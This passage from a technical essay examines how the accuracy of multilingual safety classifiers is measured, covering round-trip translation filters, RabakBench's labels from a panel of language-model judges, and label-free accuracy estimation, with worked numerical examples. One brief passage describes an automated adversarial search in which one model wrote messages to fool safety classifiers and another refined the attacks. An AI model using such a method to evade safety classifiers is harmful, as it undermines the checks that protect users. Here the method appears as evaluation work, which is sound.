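A better classifier is only indirect evidence about the labels. To see how the filter affects them, suppose that 1,000 unsafe English items are translated into the target language and back, and that the English classifier labels every English text correctly. The outward translation removes the harm from 80 items. For 60 of these, the text that comes back is also harmless, so the labels differ and the filter removes the item. For the other 20, the return translation restores the harm, much as "tit for tat" came back intact. The return translation also removes the harm from 46 of the 920 items that were still harmful in the target language.

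| | Return translation faithful | Return translation wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm kept on the way out | 874 kept | 46 removed by mistake | 920 |
| Harm lost on the way out | 60 removed | 20 kept by mistake | 80 |

Of the 894 items that remain, 20 (2.2%) have a wrong label, down from 8% before filtering. If a classifier misses 5% of truly unsafe items and passes 90% of items that have become harmless, filtering lowers its measured miss rate from 11.8% to 6.9%.

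The pass rate of the round trip is 89.4%, and it is tempting to read the other 10.6% as an error rate. It isn't the translation's error rate, which is 8%. It isn't the error rate of a safety classifier in the target language either, because the only classifier involved reads nothing but English. If e is the share of items that lose their harm on the way out, h the share of those whose harm the return translation restores, and r the share of good items that it spoils, then

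pass rate = (1 − e)(1 − r) + e × h.

The developers see only the pass rate and can't work out three unknowns from it. Suppose that 200 items lose their harm, the return translation restores it in 100 of them, and only 6 good items are spoiled. The pass rate is again 89.4%, but now 11.2% of the remaining labels are wrong. People who read the target language would have to check a sample of the items that pass to distinguish the two cases.

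Mistakes by the English classifier also make the pass rate harder to interpret. The filter compares two labels from the same classifier, so they match if it makes the same mistake twice. A classifier that marked everything as safe would produce a pass rate of 100%. CultureGuard's classifier has an F1 of about 86 on the English prompts in the project's own test, so it makes a fair number of mistakes. Suppose it marks 15% of the unsafe items as safe both before and after they are translated there and back. Then the filter keeps about 16 of the 106 items it should have removed in the first example, 9 of them with wrong labels. The share of wrong labels rises to 3.2%, and the pass rate rises to 91%.

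### The items that survive

The filter also changes what kind of text is in the test. Slang, wordplay and dialect are likely to be mistranslated on the way there or back, while plain sentences with an explicit request mostly come back intact. Borderline items drop out too, because a slight rewording can change the classifier's label. The miss rate is therefore measured on text that translates easily and that the filtering classifier labels consistently, which makes it a poor guide to the miss rate on the messages that were removed.

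In the example, suppose the classifier under test misses 5% of the 874 good items that survived and 30% of the 46 that the return translation spoiled. Its true miss rate on all 920 is 6.3%, but the filtered test gives 6.9%. The 20 wrong labels raise the measured rate, and leaving out the 46 spoiled items lowers it. These two distortions nearly cancel only because of the numbers chosen.

CultureGuard's results hint at such selection, though by the jury in step 2 rather than the round trip. On the culturally specific prompts in its test set, the final classifier has an F1 of 89.7 in English and between 94.5 and 97.2 in each of the other eight languages. The gap is wider for responses, with 81.1 in English and at least 92.2 in the other languages. The classifier probably doesn't detect harm better in Thai than in English, and English scores slightly higher on the full set of prompts. The jury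 is a likely explanation. Adapted items were kept only if the jury's majority label matched the original label, which removed disputed items, while the English originals faced no such vote.

PolyGuard, a jury member, also scores higher on the cultural prompts in all eight languages than in English. Among classifiers outside the jury, Llama Guard 3 scores higher only in French, and Granite Guardian 3.1 in five of the eight languages. The higher scores outside the jury suggest that agreement among its members is only part of the explanation. The adaptation may also have made some of the harm more explicit.

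### A high score for poor Tamil

Few projects publish both round-trip scores and human ratings of the same translations. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Lost in Localization* for RabakBench, a safety test for Singapore whose labels come from a panel of language models. They translated 1,341 items from Singlish, an English-based creole, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

To choose a translator, they compared each Singlish text with its translation, and with the Singlish that came back when the same translator reversed the translation. They measured similarity with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between two lists, scaled so that lists pointing in the same direction score 100. GPT-4o mini did best overall.

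| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of source and GPT-4o mini's translation | 69.5 | 72.8 | 29.5 |
| Similarity of source and human-verified translation | 66.6 | 72.9 | 30.8 |
| Similarity of source and GPT-4o mini's round trip | 77.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Human rating of GPT-4o mini's translation (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.09 | 2.49 |
| Human rating of human-verified translation (1 to 5) | 4.07 | 4.08 | 3.30 |

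In Tamil, the jump from 29.5 in the direct comparison to 80.5 after the round trip is poor evidence that a round trip hides bad translation. Even translations that experts had checked scored only 30.8 in the direct comparison, so the embedding model apparently gives any Tamil text a low similarity score against its Singlish source. This makes the direct comparison of little use in Tamil.

The human ratings are better evidence of translation quality than the round-trip scores. Tamil has the highest round-trip score of the three languages but by far the lowest human rating. The other three translation models that Chua and colleagues tried also had their highest round-trip scores in Tamil. Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and they were strict, giving even the verified ones 3.30. But they rated the machine translations 0.8 points lower than the verified ones, while the gap in Chinese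 and Malay was at most about a quarter of a point.

Chua and colleagues note that many Hokkien and Malay words in Singlish have no direct Tamil equivalent. A model might spell such a word in Tamil script, which would be easy to reverse but might mean nothing to a Tamil reader. That would explain the combination of scores, though the researchers did not test it. The ratings also don't measure how many Tamil labels are wrong, since a badly translated insult can still be insulting.

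### Three checks on one set of translations

A round-trip translation can be more informative alongside other checks. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) studied whether safety training makes chatbots less helpful in some languages than in others. They compared four chatbots with copies from which they had removed the refusal mechanism. The test prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. GPT-4o translated 300 of them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged which response was more helpful.

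For most of the chatbots, safety training reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English, but Qwen3 showed the opposite pattern. In a comparison covering three chatbots, the safety-trained versions had a win rate of 68% in English, 64% in Chinese, 59% in Thai and 56% in Korean. Bad translation could cause this gap by making harmless prompts sound more dangerous, so the researchers checked for it in three ways.

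They began with automatic quality scores for 650 translated prompts per language. On CometKiwi, a model that rates a translation by comparing it with its source, average scores ranged from 0.77 for Chinese to 0.83 for Korean. Korean had the highest average score but also the largest loss of helpfulness among the three languages above, the opposite of what we would expect if bad translation caused the loss. An average can still hide a few prompts whose meaning changed completely.

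Native speakers then rated 50 prompts per language for naturalness and for faithfulness to the English. Yoon and colleagues report results for Korean and Chinese, where faithfulness averaged 4.76 and 4.78 out of 5 and no prompt received the lowest mark. This is the most direct evidence of the three, but the sample is small. Even if none of the 50 prompts in a language had changed its label, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of changed labels among all the translations would extend to 7%. For Thai, Arabic and Vietnamese, the evidence comes from the automatic scores.

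Finally, Google's translation service put the chatbots' responses into English, and GPT-5-mini judged them again. Across 2,700 comparisons in Chinese, Korean and Thai, the average win rate of the safety-trained versions fell from 58.7% to 58.1%. The gaps between languages were much larger, at 4 to 13 points, so they probably did not come from how the judge handled non-English text. Scores for individual comparisons were less stable, with a correlation of 0.78 between the two rounds. Such changes largely cancel out in an average, but a filter like CultureGuard's acts on each item separately, so they would alter many of its decisions about which items to keep.

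This last check cannot detect a badly translated prompt. If a harmless question had become alarming in Korean, the safety-trained chatbot might have given a guarded answer that would look just as guarded after translation into English. Only the automatic scores and the native speakers' ratings address that possibility.

### Comparing verdicts in two languages

Developers can also test a classifier directly by translating in only one direction. They translate messages written in the target language into English, run the classifier on both versions and count how often the results differ. Unlike CultureGuard's filter, this test runs a classifier on text in the target language, and it can use messages from real users.

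When the verdicts differ, one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. If they differ on 12% of messages, the error rates of the two routes must add up to at least 12%, and either the direct or the translated verdicts could account for all of it. Messages that both routes get wrong do not show up as disagreements, and these could include slang that neither the translator nor the classifier handles.

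Human labels can show which route is more accurate. In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) gathered ten datasets of human-written text in 17 languages that people had labelled for toxicity or hate speech. They measured accuracy with AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic message a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC doesn't require a cut-off between safe and unsafe, so it doesn't directly give a miss rate.

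The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had been trained on a different kind of data. It did so in only three of seven languages when a direct classifier trained on matching data was available. The datasets come from different sources and define toxicity differently, so Bell and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about any single language. Their overall results still support using translation into English as a second opinion where no suitable classifier exists.

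The advantage of translation grew with the translator's quality and the amount of web text in the language. When the two verdicts disagree, the direct classifier is therefore more likely to be at fault in German than in a language with little text online. The same caution applies to CultureGuard's filter, which also translates text back into English before classifying it. Hindi, one of CultureGuard's languages, has about 70 times as many documents as Amharic in the web collection that Bell and colleagues used to measure resources. A filter that works well in Hindi might work much worse in Amharic.

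Translation models can also refuse to translate harmful text. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose language model, declined to translate some of the toxic messages, most often in Thai. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language, and the retrained model translated every message in a sample that people checked by hand. Developers who drop the refused messages before comparing verdicts lose some of the most harmful text and may underestimate the miss rate. Joshi and colleagues chose Google Translate partly because it does not refuse harmful text.

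## RabakBench: labels from a panel of language models

Translation works only when the English text already has a trustworthy label. Developers who start from local text have no such label, and paying people to read thousands of messages is often too expensive. Many now use machine judges, language models that label items or grade responses in place of people. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used them to label RabakBench, the Singlish safety test whose Tamil translations came up in the last section.

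### From web forums to labels

All 1,341 items were originally in Singlish. Most came from local web forums, some as posted and some rewritten as chatbot requests. The other 293 came from an automated search for hard cases. One language model wrote messages meant to fool a safety classifier, a second studied the results and suggested better attacks, and a person discarded messages that made no sense or didn't sound local.

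Chua and colleagues sorted harm into six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm, physical violence and other misconduct. Six trained experts fluent in Singlish and six candidate language models labelled the same 50 examples. The researchers chose the three models that best matched the experts: Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model marked every item yes or no for each category, and the majority answer became the label. The Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations kept the labels of the Singlish originals.

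### The Alternative Annotator Test

The researchers chose the judges using the Alt-Test, which *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced for tasks without gold labels. The test needs at least three people to label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. It leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the machine judge agrees with the others at least as well as that person does.

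Suppose three annotators and a judge label five messages.

| Message | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Machine judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2 | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 5 | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |

To compare the judge with A, we check how well each agrees with B and C. The judge wins on message 2, where it agrees with both of them and A agrees with neither. It loses on message 4 and ties on the other three. The judge therefore does at least as well as A on four of the five messages, so its advantage probability over A is 0.8. The same count gives 0.8 over B and over C, so the average advantage probability, which is the mean of the three, is also 0.8.

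Ties count in the judge's favour, so a value of 0.8 does not mean 80% accuracy. Ties also count in the annotator's favour, so A and B each do at least as well as the judge on four of the five messages (0.8), and C does on all five (1.0). The full test compares the two figures for each annotator. It subtracts a margin from the annotator's figure, because a machine is cheaper, and uses a t-test to check whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the result. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge passes if, after a correction for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the annotators.

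Chua and colleagues ranked their six candidates by average advantage probability. They don't report a margin or the share of experts each candidate beat. Their results therefore show which candidates were closest to the experts, but not whether any passed the full test.

Language models often fail this kind of test. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that works when different people label different items. It replaces one human label per item with the model's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. No model passed on the hate speech dataset Measuring-Hate-Speech, although the candidates included GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than RabakBench's judges. On DICES-350, a set of safety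 ratings of chatbot conversations, 10 of 11 models lowered the panel's agreement.

### What 50 examples can show

Kappa with the experts' consensus is 0.72 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.69 for o3-mini and 0.68 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the three selected judges. These figures are respectable for slang-heavy text but uncertain, because they come from only 50 examples. If kappa was computed on a single safe-or-unsafe verdict per example, and about three-quarters of the examples are unsafe, as in the full set, then a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to five or six disagreements and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.94. If kappa pools the answers for all six categories, the interval is somewhat narrower. Either way, the ranking of the three judges could easily change with another 50 examples.

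The figures probably also make the judges look slightly better than they are. Chua and colleagues appear to have computed them on the same examples they used to pick the best three of six judges, and judges picked for high scores tend to have scored well partly by luck. The majority vote may be better than any single judge because it removes errors that only one of the three makes, though it keeps any error that two of them share.

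Rare categories are a harder problem, because a judge can miss one entirely and still pass the test. Suppose three of the 50 examples concern self-harm, and a judge matches the experts on everything else but never recognises self-harm. It ties with every expert on 47 examples and loses on three, for an advantage probability of 0.94. Each expert scores 1.00 against the judge. The gap of 0.06 is well within the 0.2 margin, so the judge passes the full test against all six experts.

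Calderon and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a dataset of ratings for machine-written summaries. People gave the top score for consistency with the source text 89% of the time. Only Mistral passed, and it gave the top score about as often. They suggest weighting the items so that rare labels count as much as common ones. For the self-harm category in the example, weighting would lower the judge's advantage probability from 0.94 to 0.50, and the judge would fail.

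Weighting reveals when a judge misses all three self-harm examples, but three examples are too few to estimate its miss rate precisely. If a judge recognised all three, the Wilson interval for its true miss rate would still run from 0% to 56%. The upper limit would fall to 7% if the experts labelled about 50 self-harm examples and the judge recognised every one.

Strength in one category is also weak evidence of strength in another. In a dataset on emotional support for queer teenagers, Calderon and colleagues found that every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine qualities.

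### Labels that follow the instructions

Human experts and machine judges can agree and still apply a questionable rule. Chua and colleagues give the Singlish phrase "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) as an example of hyperbole. They write that local people recognise it as an expression of frustration, but most classifiers flag it as serious self-harm. Yet the instructions for their machine judges list a sentence about failing exams and jumping down the MRT track as an example of suicidal ideation. The panel probably labels such messages unsafe, in which case a classifier that correctly treats one as hyperbole is scored as having missed an unsafe message.

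The instructions also count swearing about a long queue as misconduct, under "not socially accepted". Many commercial classifiers have no such rule. Chua and colleagues mapped each classifier's categories to RabakBench's and acknowledge that the fit is imprecise. Some of the measured misses will therefore reflect differences in policy.

Other instructions are deliberately specific to Singapore. The country's constitution and employment guidelines do not list sexuality as a protected trait, so the judges had to label abuse about sexuality as an insult instead of hate. This leaves the overall unsafe label unchanged, but it lowers the category scores of a classifier that labels such abuse as hate.

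### Validated in Singlish, used in Tamil

The experts and the judges all worked on Singlish text. This is an advantage because a judge's weak grasp of Tamil could not distort the labels. But the kappas measure agreement only on the Singlish labels, and translation can add errors.

If the panel were wrong on 10% of the Singlish items, and translation independently changed the correct answer for 5%, about 14% of the Tamil labels would be wrong, rather than 15%, because a few errors would cancel out. Nobody has measured how often translation changes the correct answer in RabakBench, since the people who rated the Tamil translations scored their quality and did not relabel them for harm.

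### The 13 classifiers

Chua and colleagues ran 13 classifiers on all four versions of the test. These are the F1 scores of eight of them, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Classifier | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
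| Llama Guard 3 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 | 51.4 |
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 | 47.3 |
| DuoGuard | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 | 45.0 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 | 28.4 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 21.5 |

Of the other five, Google Cloud Model Armor averages 69.5, Azure AI Content Safety 66.2, PolyGuard 51.6, OpenAI Moderation 51.1 and ShieldGemma 31.7. In Tamil, PolyGuard, OpenAI Moderation and ShieldGemma all score 15 or below in every category of harm.

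The collapses are the most reliable result. Each language has about 1,027 items labelled unsafe. In Tamil, Bedrock's F1 of 0.6 out of 100 means it caught about three of them, while Perspective caught about five and WildGuard about twelve. Bad labels or bad translations can't explain this, because Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard each flagged more than 60% of the same texts. WildGuard did nearly as well as the leaders in Singlish, which makes it the clearest warning against relying on a score from another language.

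High F1 scores need careful interpretation because 76.6% of the items are labelled unsafe. A program that flagged every message would have an F1 of 86.7, above the average of every classifier tested, so a classifier can raise its score by flagging more. Llama Guard 4 may have done this in Tamil, where its F1 is 13 points higher than in Singlish. Its scores for specific categories are lower in Tamil, at 19.4 for self-harm (54.9 in Singlish) and 22.3 for explicit sexual content (50.5 in Singlish). It seems to flag a lot of Tamil text without identifying what is wrong with it.

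Even the two classifiers that do well overall are weaker on particular harms. For suicidal ideation, gpt-oss-safeguard drops from 71.5 in Singlish to 42.8 in Tamil, and Qwen3Guard from 55.0 to 38.2. It is unclear whether the classifiers or the translations cause these drops, but an overall F1 of 83 is not good evidence that a classifier will catch suicidal messages in Tamil.

The set-up also favoured these two. Gpt-oss-safeguard received RabakBench's own list of harms as its policy, while the others applied their built-in rules. For Qwen3Guard, the researchers counted the verdict "controversial" as a flag. The automated search for hard cases had targeted LionGuard and four of the 13 classifiers (OpenAI Moderation, Bedrock, Azure and Llama Guard 3). Up to 293 items are in the test partly because one of these five systems misclassified them.

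Machine labels can also favour a classifier that makes the same mistakes as the panel. Suppose 77% of items are truly unsafe and the panel mislabels 10% of both the safe and the unsafe ones. Against the panel's labels, a classifier that made no mistakes would have an F1 of about 93, and one that repeated all the panel's mistakes would score 100. Gpt-oss-safeguard comes from the same company as o3-mini and works from the same list of harms as the panel, so it may share some of the panel's errors. Chua and colleagues did not test for this.

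### Intervals that are too narrow

Chua and colleagues print a 95% interval beside each F1 score. For Bedrock in Singlish the score is 66.50 and the interval is 66.42 to 66.58, or 0.08 points either side. That is surprisingly precise for 1,341 items. For a simple proportion of 70%, the formula for a 95% interval gives

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/1,341) = 0.025,

or 2.5 points either side. F1 is not a simple proportion, but in this range its uncertainty is about the same size. The printed interval is some 30 times too narrow.

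RabakBench describes the intervals as bootstrapped. A bootstrap draws 1,341 items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and calculates F1 on them. It does this many times, often 1,000. The middle 95% of the scores is a reasonable 95% interval for F1.

A common mistake is to calculate an interval for the mean of those 1,000 scores instead. The mean is known more precisely than any single score by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, and dividing 2.5 points by 32 gives 0.08, the printed width. This interval describes the precision of the simulation, so running the simulation for longer would narrow it even if nobody labelled another item.

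Bedrock's Tamil score fits the same explanation. Bedrock caught about three unsafe items, so another sample of messages might easily have given one or six, and the interval should extend about 0.6 points either side of the score. The printed interval, 0.55 to 0.59, is again about 30 times too narrow. Chua and colleagues do not state how many draws they made or how they calculated the intervals, so this explanation is inferred from the widths.

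The scores for single categories in the appendix have the same problem, and they are based on far fewer unsafe items. The interval for gpt-oss-safeguard on suicidal ideation in Tamil runs from 42.4 to 43.1. Widened by a factor of 32, it would be about 32 to 54. The model's Singlish score of 71.5 would have an interval of about 62 to 81, so the drop between the two languages is still too large to be luck. But the 0.6-point gap between the averages of Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard is too small to rank them by.

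### How other projects check their judges

RabakBench's validation is fairly thorough by the standards of the field. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) searched a large archive of language-technology papers and found 33 that used machine judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight of these did not compare the judge with human or gold labels, and three of the eight judged text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Only four of the 33 dealt with safety or toxicity, and three of those had no human check.

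Twenty-three papers did compare the judge with people or gold labels, but sometimes only in English. One project built a dialogue judge for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but checked it against human ratings only in English. The survey covers judges that grade other systems' output, not those that label data directly, so RabakBench falls outside its scope. Doğruöz and colleagues note that the distinction is fading, because benchmark builders use machine labels to grade other models, as RabakBench does.

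The survey cites an average kappa of about 0.3 over 25 languages as evidence that judges are unreliable across languages. The figure comes from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025). Fu and Liu gave five models the same questions and answers in several languages and treated a model's verdicts in each language as a separate rater. The kappa therefore measures how consistently each model judged the same material across languages, though it is easy to misread as agreement with people. None of the five tasks concerned safety.

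The low kappa is also partly due to the design. Fu and Liu submitted only correct reference answers, so an ideal judge would have approved them all. Kappa can be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as it can when harmful messages are rare. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers on one question-answering set, yet its kappa across languages was 0.14. If its approval rate was similar in every language, its verdicts in any two languages matched on about 96% of the questions. More worryingly, GPT-3.5 approved only 56% of the reference summaries in another set, and consistency with English tended to be weaker in low-resource languages.

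Consistency across languages is a poor substitute for accuracy. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both for a judge on six datasets. The judge was most consistent on MMLU-ProX, with a kappa of 0.55, but only 56% of its verdicts there were correct. On XStoryCloze, its kappa was 0.24 and its accuracy was 74%.

Some safety studies find much better agreement between models and people. In their MultiJail study, Zhang and colleagues compared 300 of GPT-5.2's grades with those of two human raters and found kappas of 0.80 and 0.83. Three machine judges from different companies also agreed well with each other on 9,450 responses, with a kappa of 0.75.

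The task was easier than RabakBench's. GPT-5.2 had to label whether a chatbot refused a harmful request or helped with it, and refusals are usually plain and written in standard language. RabakBench's judges had to sort slang and insults into six categories under local rules.

The human ratings were also weaker, because the raters relied on machine translation for most of the languages. Agreement was perfect in Swahili, for example, but the raters would have missed anything lost in the English translation. Each language had only 30 responses, most of them probably safe. If four of the 30 are unsafe and the judge misses one, kappa drops from 1.00 to 0.84. Although the study is good evidence that a strong model can recognise refusals in many languages, it is weak evidence that such a model can label Tamil insults.

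A direct check of RabakBench's Tamil labels would be fairly small. Calderon and colleagues recommend testing a judge separately in each setting where it will be used, with at least three annotators per setting. Three Tamil speakers could label 100 of the Tamil items without seeing the Singlish, and their majority verdicts could be compared with the inherited labels. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items often suffice for their test, though binary labels need more. The speakers would also have to label extra items chosen to cover self-harm and other rare categories. Their labels would also reveal harm lost in translation, which testing the judges on Singlish cannot detect.

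## Civil Comments: estimating accuracy from agreement between classifiers

RabakBench takes the majority verdict of three language models as the correct label. Agreement can also be used to estimate accuracy without deciding the label of any message. If several classifiers are run on the same unlabelled messages, how often they agree with one another can, under certain assumptions, determine how accurate each one is. This is a form of label-free estimation, which estimates accuracy from classifiers' outputs on unlabelled text. The best test of this method on harmful text uses Civil Comments, a large set of English online comments that people have labelled toxic or not.

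### Three classifiers and no labels

The idea comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records that contain mistakes when nobody knows the true answers. They estimated each observer's error rates anyway, with a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). Applied to safety classifiers, it works like this:

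1. Guess a label for every message, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate the prevalence and each classifier's miss rate and false alarm rate.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each message is unsafe, giving more weight to the classifiers that now look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

With three classifiers and a simplifying assumption, a little algebra does the same job. Suppose that the classifiers err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another no more likely. Suppose also that each is as likely to err on a safe message as on an unsafe one. Two classifiers with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong:

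agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

We define q as twice a classifier's accuracy minus one, so q is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier. The agreement rate between two classifiers gives the product of their q values. Three classifiers form three pairs, which is enough to find all three q values.

| Pair | Agreement | Product of the two q values |
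|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's q: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So q is 0.8 for A, 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 for B and 0.32/0.8 = 0.4 for C. This gives accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% without using any labelled messages.

Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that most of the classifiers do better than chance. The agreement rates come from a sample, which adds uncertainty to the estimates. With 1,000 messages, the 95% interval for A's accuracy extends about five points either side of 90%. With 100,000 messages it shrinks to half a point, but the narrower interval is not evidence that the errors are independent.

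### When unsafe messages are rare

Few safety classifiers err equally often on safe and unsafe messages. The classifier in the first section's example missed 30% of unsafe messages and flagged 0.8% of safe ones. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) drops the assumption that the two error rates are equal and estimates each separately.

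They work with covariance instead of agreement. For two classifiers, this is the share of messages that both flag, minus the share that both would flag if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. If their errors are independent among unsafe messages and also among safe ones, then

covariance of A and B = p(1 − p) × J(A) × J(B),

where p is the prevalence and J is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false alarm rate. Once J is known, the share of messages that a classifier flags gives both error rates:

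miss rate = 1 − share flagged − (1 − p) × J

false alarm rate = share flagged − p × J.

Suppose A flags 17% of messages, B flags 16% and C flags 15%, and A and B flag the same 6.5% of messages. If A and B flagged messages independently, they would overlap on 0.17 × 0.16 = 2.72%, so their covariance is 0.065 − 0.0272 = 0.0378. Suppose the covariance is 0.0315 for A and C and 0.0270 for B and C. Multiplying and dividing as before gives √(0.0378 × 0.0315 / 0.0270) = 0.21, which is J(A) times √(p(1 − p)). If the prevalence p is 10%, J(A) is 0.21/0.3 = 0.7. A's miss rate is then 1 − 0.17 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 20%, and its false alarm rate is 0.17 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 10%.

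The estimate depends heavily on the assumed prevalence. If a developer assumes that 20% of messages are unsafe, A's estimated miss rate from the same flags is 41%. Epidemiologists sometimes know how common a disease is, but a developer rarely knows how common harmful messages are in a language without labels.

Jaffe and colleagues offer two ways to estimate the prevalence. One uses the share of messages that three classifiers all flag. In the example, A, B and C would all flag 3.45% of messages if the prevalence were 10%, but only 2.79% if it were 20%. The other method tries every possible prevalence, works out the error rates each would imply, and keeps the value that makes the observed pattern of verdicts most likely. Both estimates converge on the true prevalence as the number of messages grows, provided the errors are independent across whole groups of classifiers and not only pairs.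 But the estimated error rates become numerically unstable when nearly all messages belong to one class, as they do in live traffic where 1% are unsafe.

The main test on real data used ten classifiers that distinguish gamma rays from background readings. Combining their outputs using the estimated error rates beat both majority voting and an earlier method. This is encouraging, but it tests only the combined output. Estimated error rates can be accurate enough to weight votes but still too rough to publish as a miss rate.

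### Contradictions as evidence of error

If one classifier calls a phrase a city and another calls it an animal, at least one of them is wrong. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines evidence from such contradictions with evidence from agreement. It uses rules about which categories exclude each other, such as city and animal, and which contain others, as animal contains cat. The method looks for the labels and error rates that best fit the classifiers' outputs and the rules overall, since usually no solution satisfies every rule.

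They tested it on 553,940 noun phrases, using six classifiers from a project that extracts facts from the web. With seven mutually exclusive categories, the gap between estimated and true error rates was 0.152, against 0.229 for the best method that ignored the rules. With 11 categories and both types of rule, it was 0.180 against 0.291. On a version of the task without any rules, the new method still did best, at 0.0037. Majority voting came close, at 0.0047, but Dawid and Skene's method, which often starts from a majority vote, did much worse, at 0.071.

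Safety policies offer some rules of this kind. A message that encourages suicide must also be unsafe overall, so a system that flags it for suicide but rates it safe has made an error. Mutually exclusive harms are harder to find, because one message can be hateful, sexual and threatening at once. The larger limitation is that the rules can't reveal an error when every classifier rates a harmful message safe in every category, as may happen with a threat in unfamiliar slang, because those ratings are consistent with each other.

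### When classifiers fail together

Suppose that a tenth of the messages contain slang that none of the three classifiers has seen, and that all three get every one of them wrong. On the other nine-tenths they perform exactly as before. Because they always agree on the slang, their agreement rates rise from 74%, 66% and 62% to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%. The formula now gives these results:

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
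|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 90.4% |
| B | 72% | 82.9% |
| C | 63% | 74.0% |

A has lost nine points of accuracy, but its estimated accuracy has gone up slightly. B and C appear to have improved by three or four points, but they have become worse.

A fourth classifier provides a partial check. Four classifiers form six pairs, which is more than the formula needs, so the results can be inconsistent. If the errors are independent, the product for A and B times the product for C and D must equal the product for A and C times the product for B and D. Adding a classifier with 60% accuracy on ordinary messages and the same failure on slang gives 0.092 on one side and 0.081 on the other. With enough messages, a developer would notice the mismatch.

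But the check fails when the classifiers are about equally good. Suppose four classifiers are each 85% accurate on ordinary messages and all misclassify the slang. Every pair agrees on 77% of messages, so the equations fit perfectly, and the formula estimates each classifier's accuracy at 87% when it is actually 76.5%.

The more general method cannot detect unsafe messages that every classifier treats like harmless ones, however many classifiers it uses. Suppose the earlier example, in which A misses 20% of unsafe messages, has 100,000 messages, 10,000 of them unsafe. Now suppose that 2,500 of the other 90,000 are actually threats in local slang, and that each classifier flags a random 10% of these, just as it does with harmless messages. The flag rates and covariances don't change, so the estimated miss rate is still 20%. But A misses 2,000 of the original 10,000 unsafe messages and 2,250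 of the slang threats, or 34% of all 12,500.

RabakBench's results for Tamil show how much the three-classifier formula can overestimate accuracy. AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Perspective and WildGuard missed nearly all of the unsafe messages, which make up about three-quarters of the test. If they also flagged few of the harmless messages, any two of them agreed on about 99% of the test because they almost never flagged anything. The formula would then put the accuracy of each at 99% or more, while their true accuracy would be about 24%.

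Disagreement is more trustworthy evidence than agreement because, as with direct and translated verdicts, every disagreement means at least one error, whether or not the errors are independent. In the original example, the three classifiers are not unanimous on 49% of messages, so their average error rate is at least 49%/3, or 16%. The true average is 20%. With the slang added, the minimum is 15% and the true average is 28%. A developer can therefore use unlabelled messages to find a minimum for the classifiers' average error rate, but not a maximum.

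### How often language models share errors

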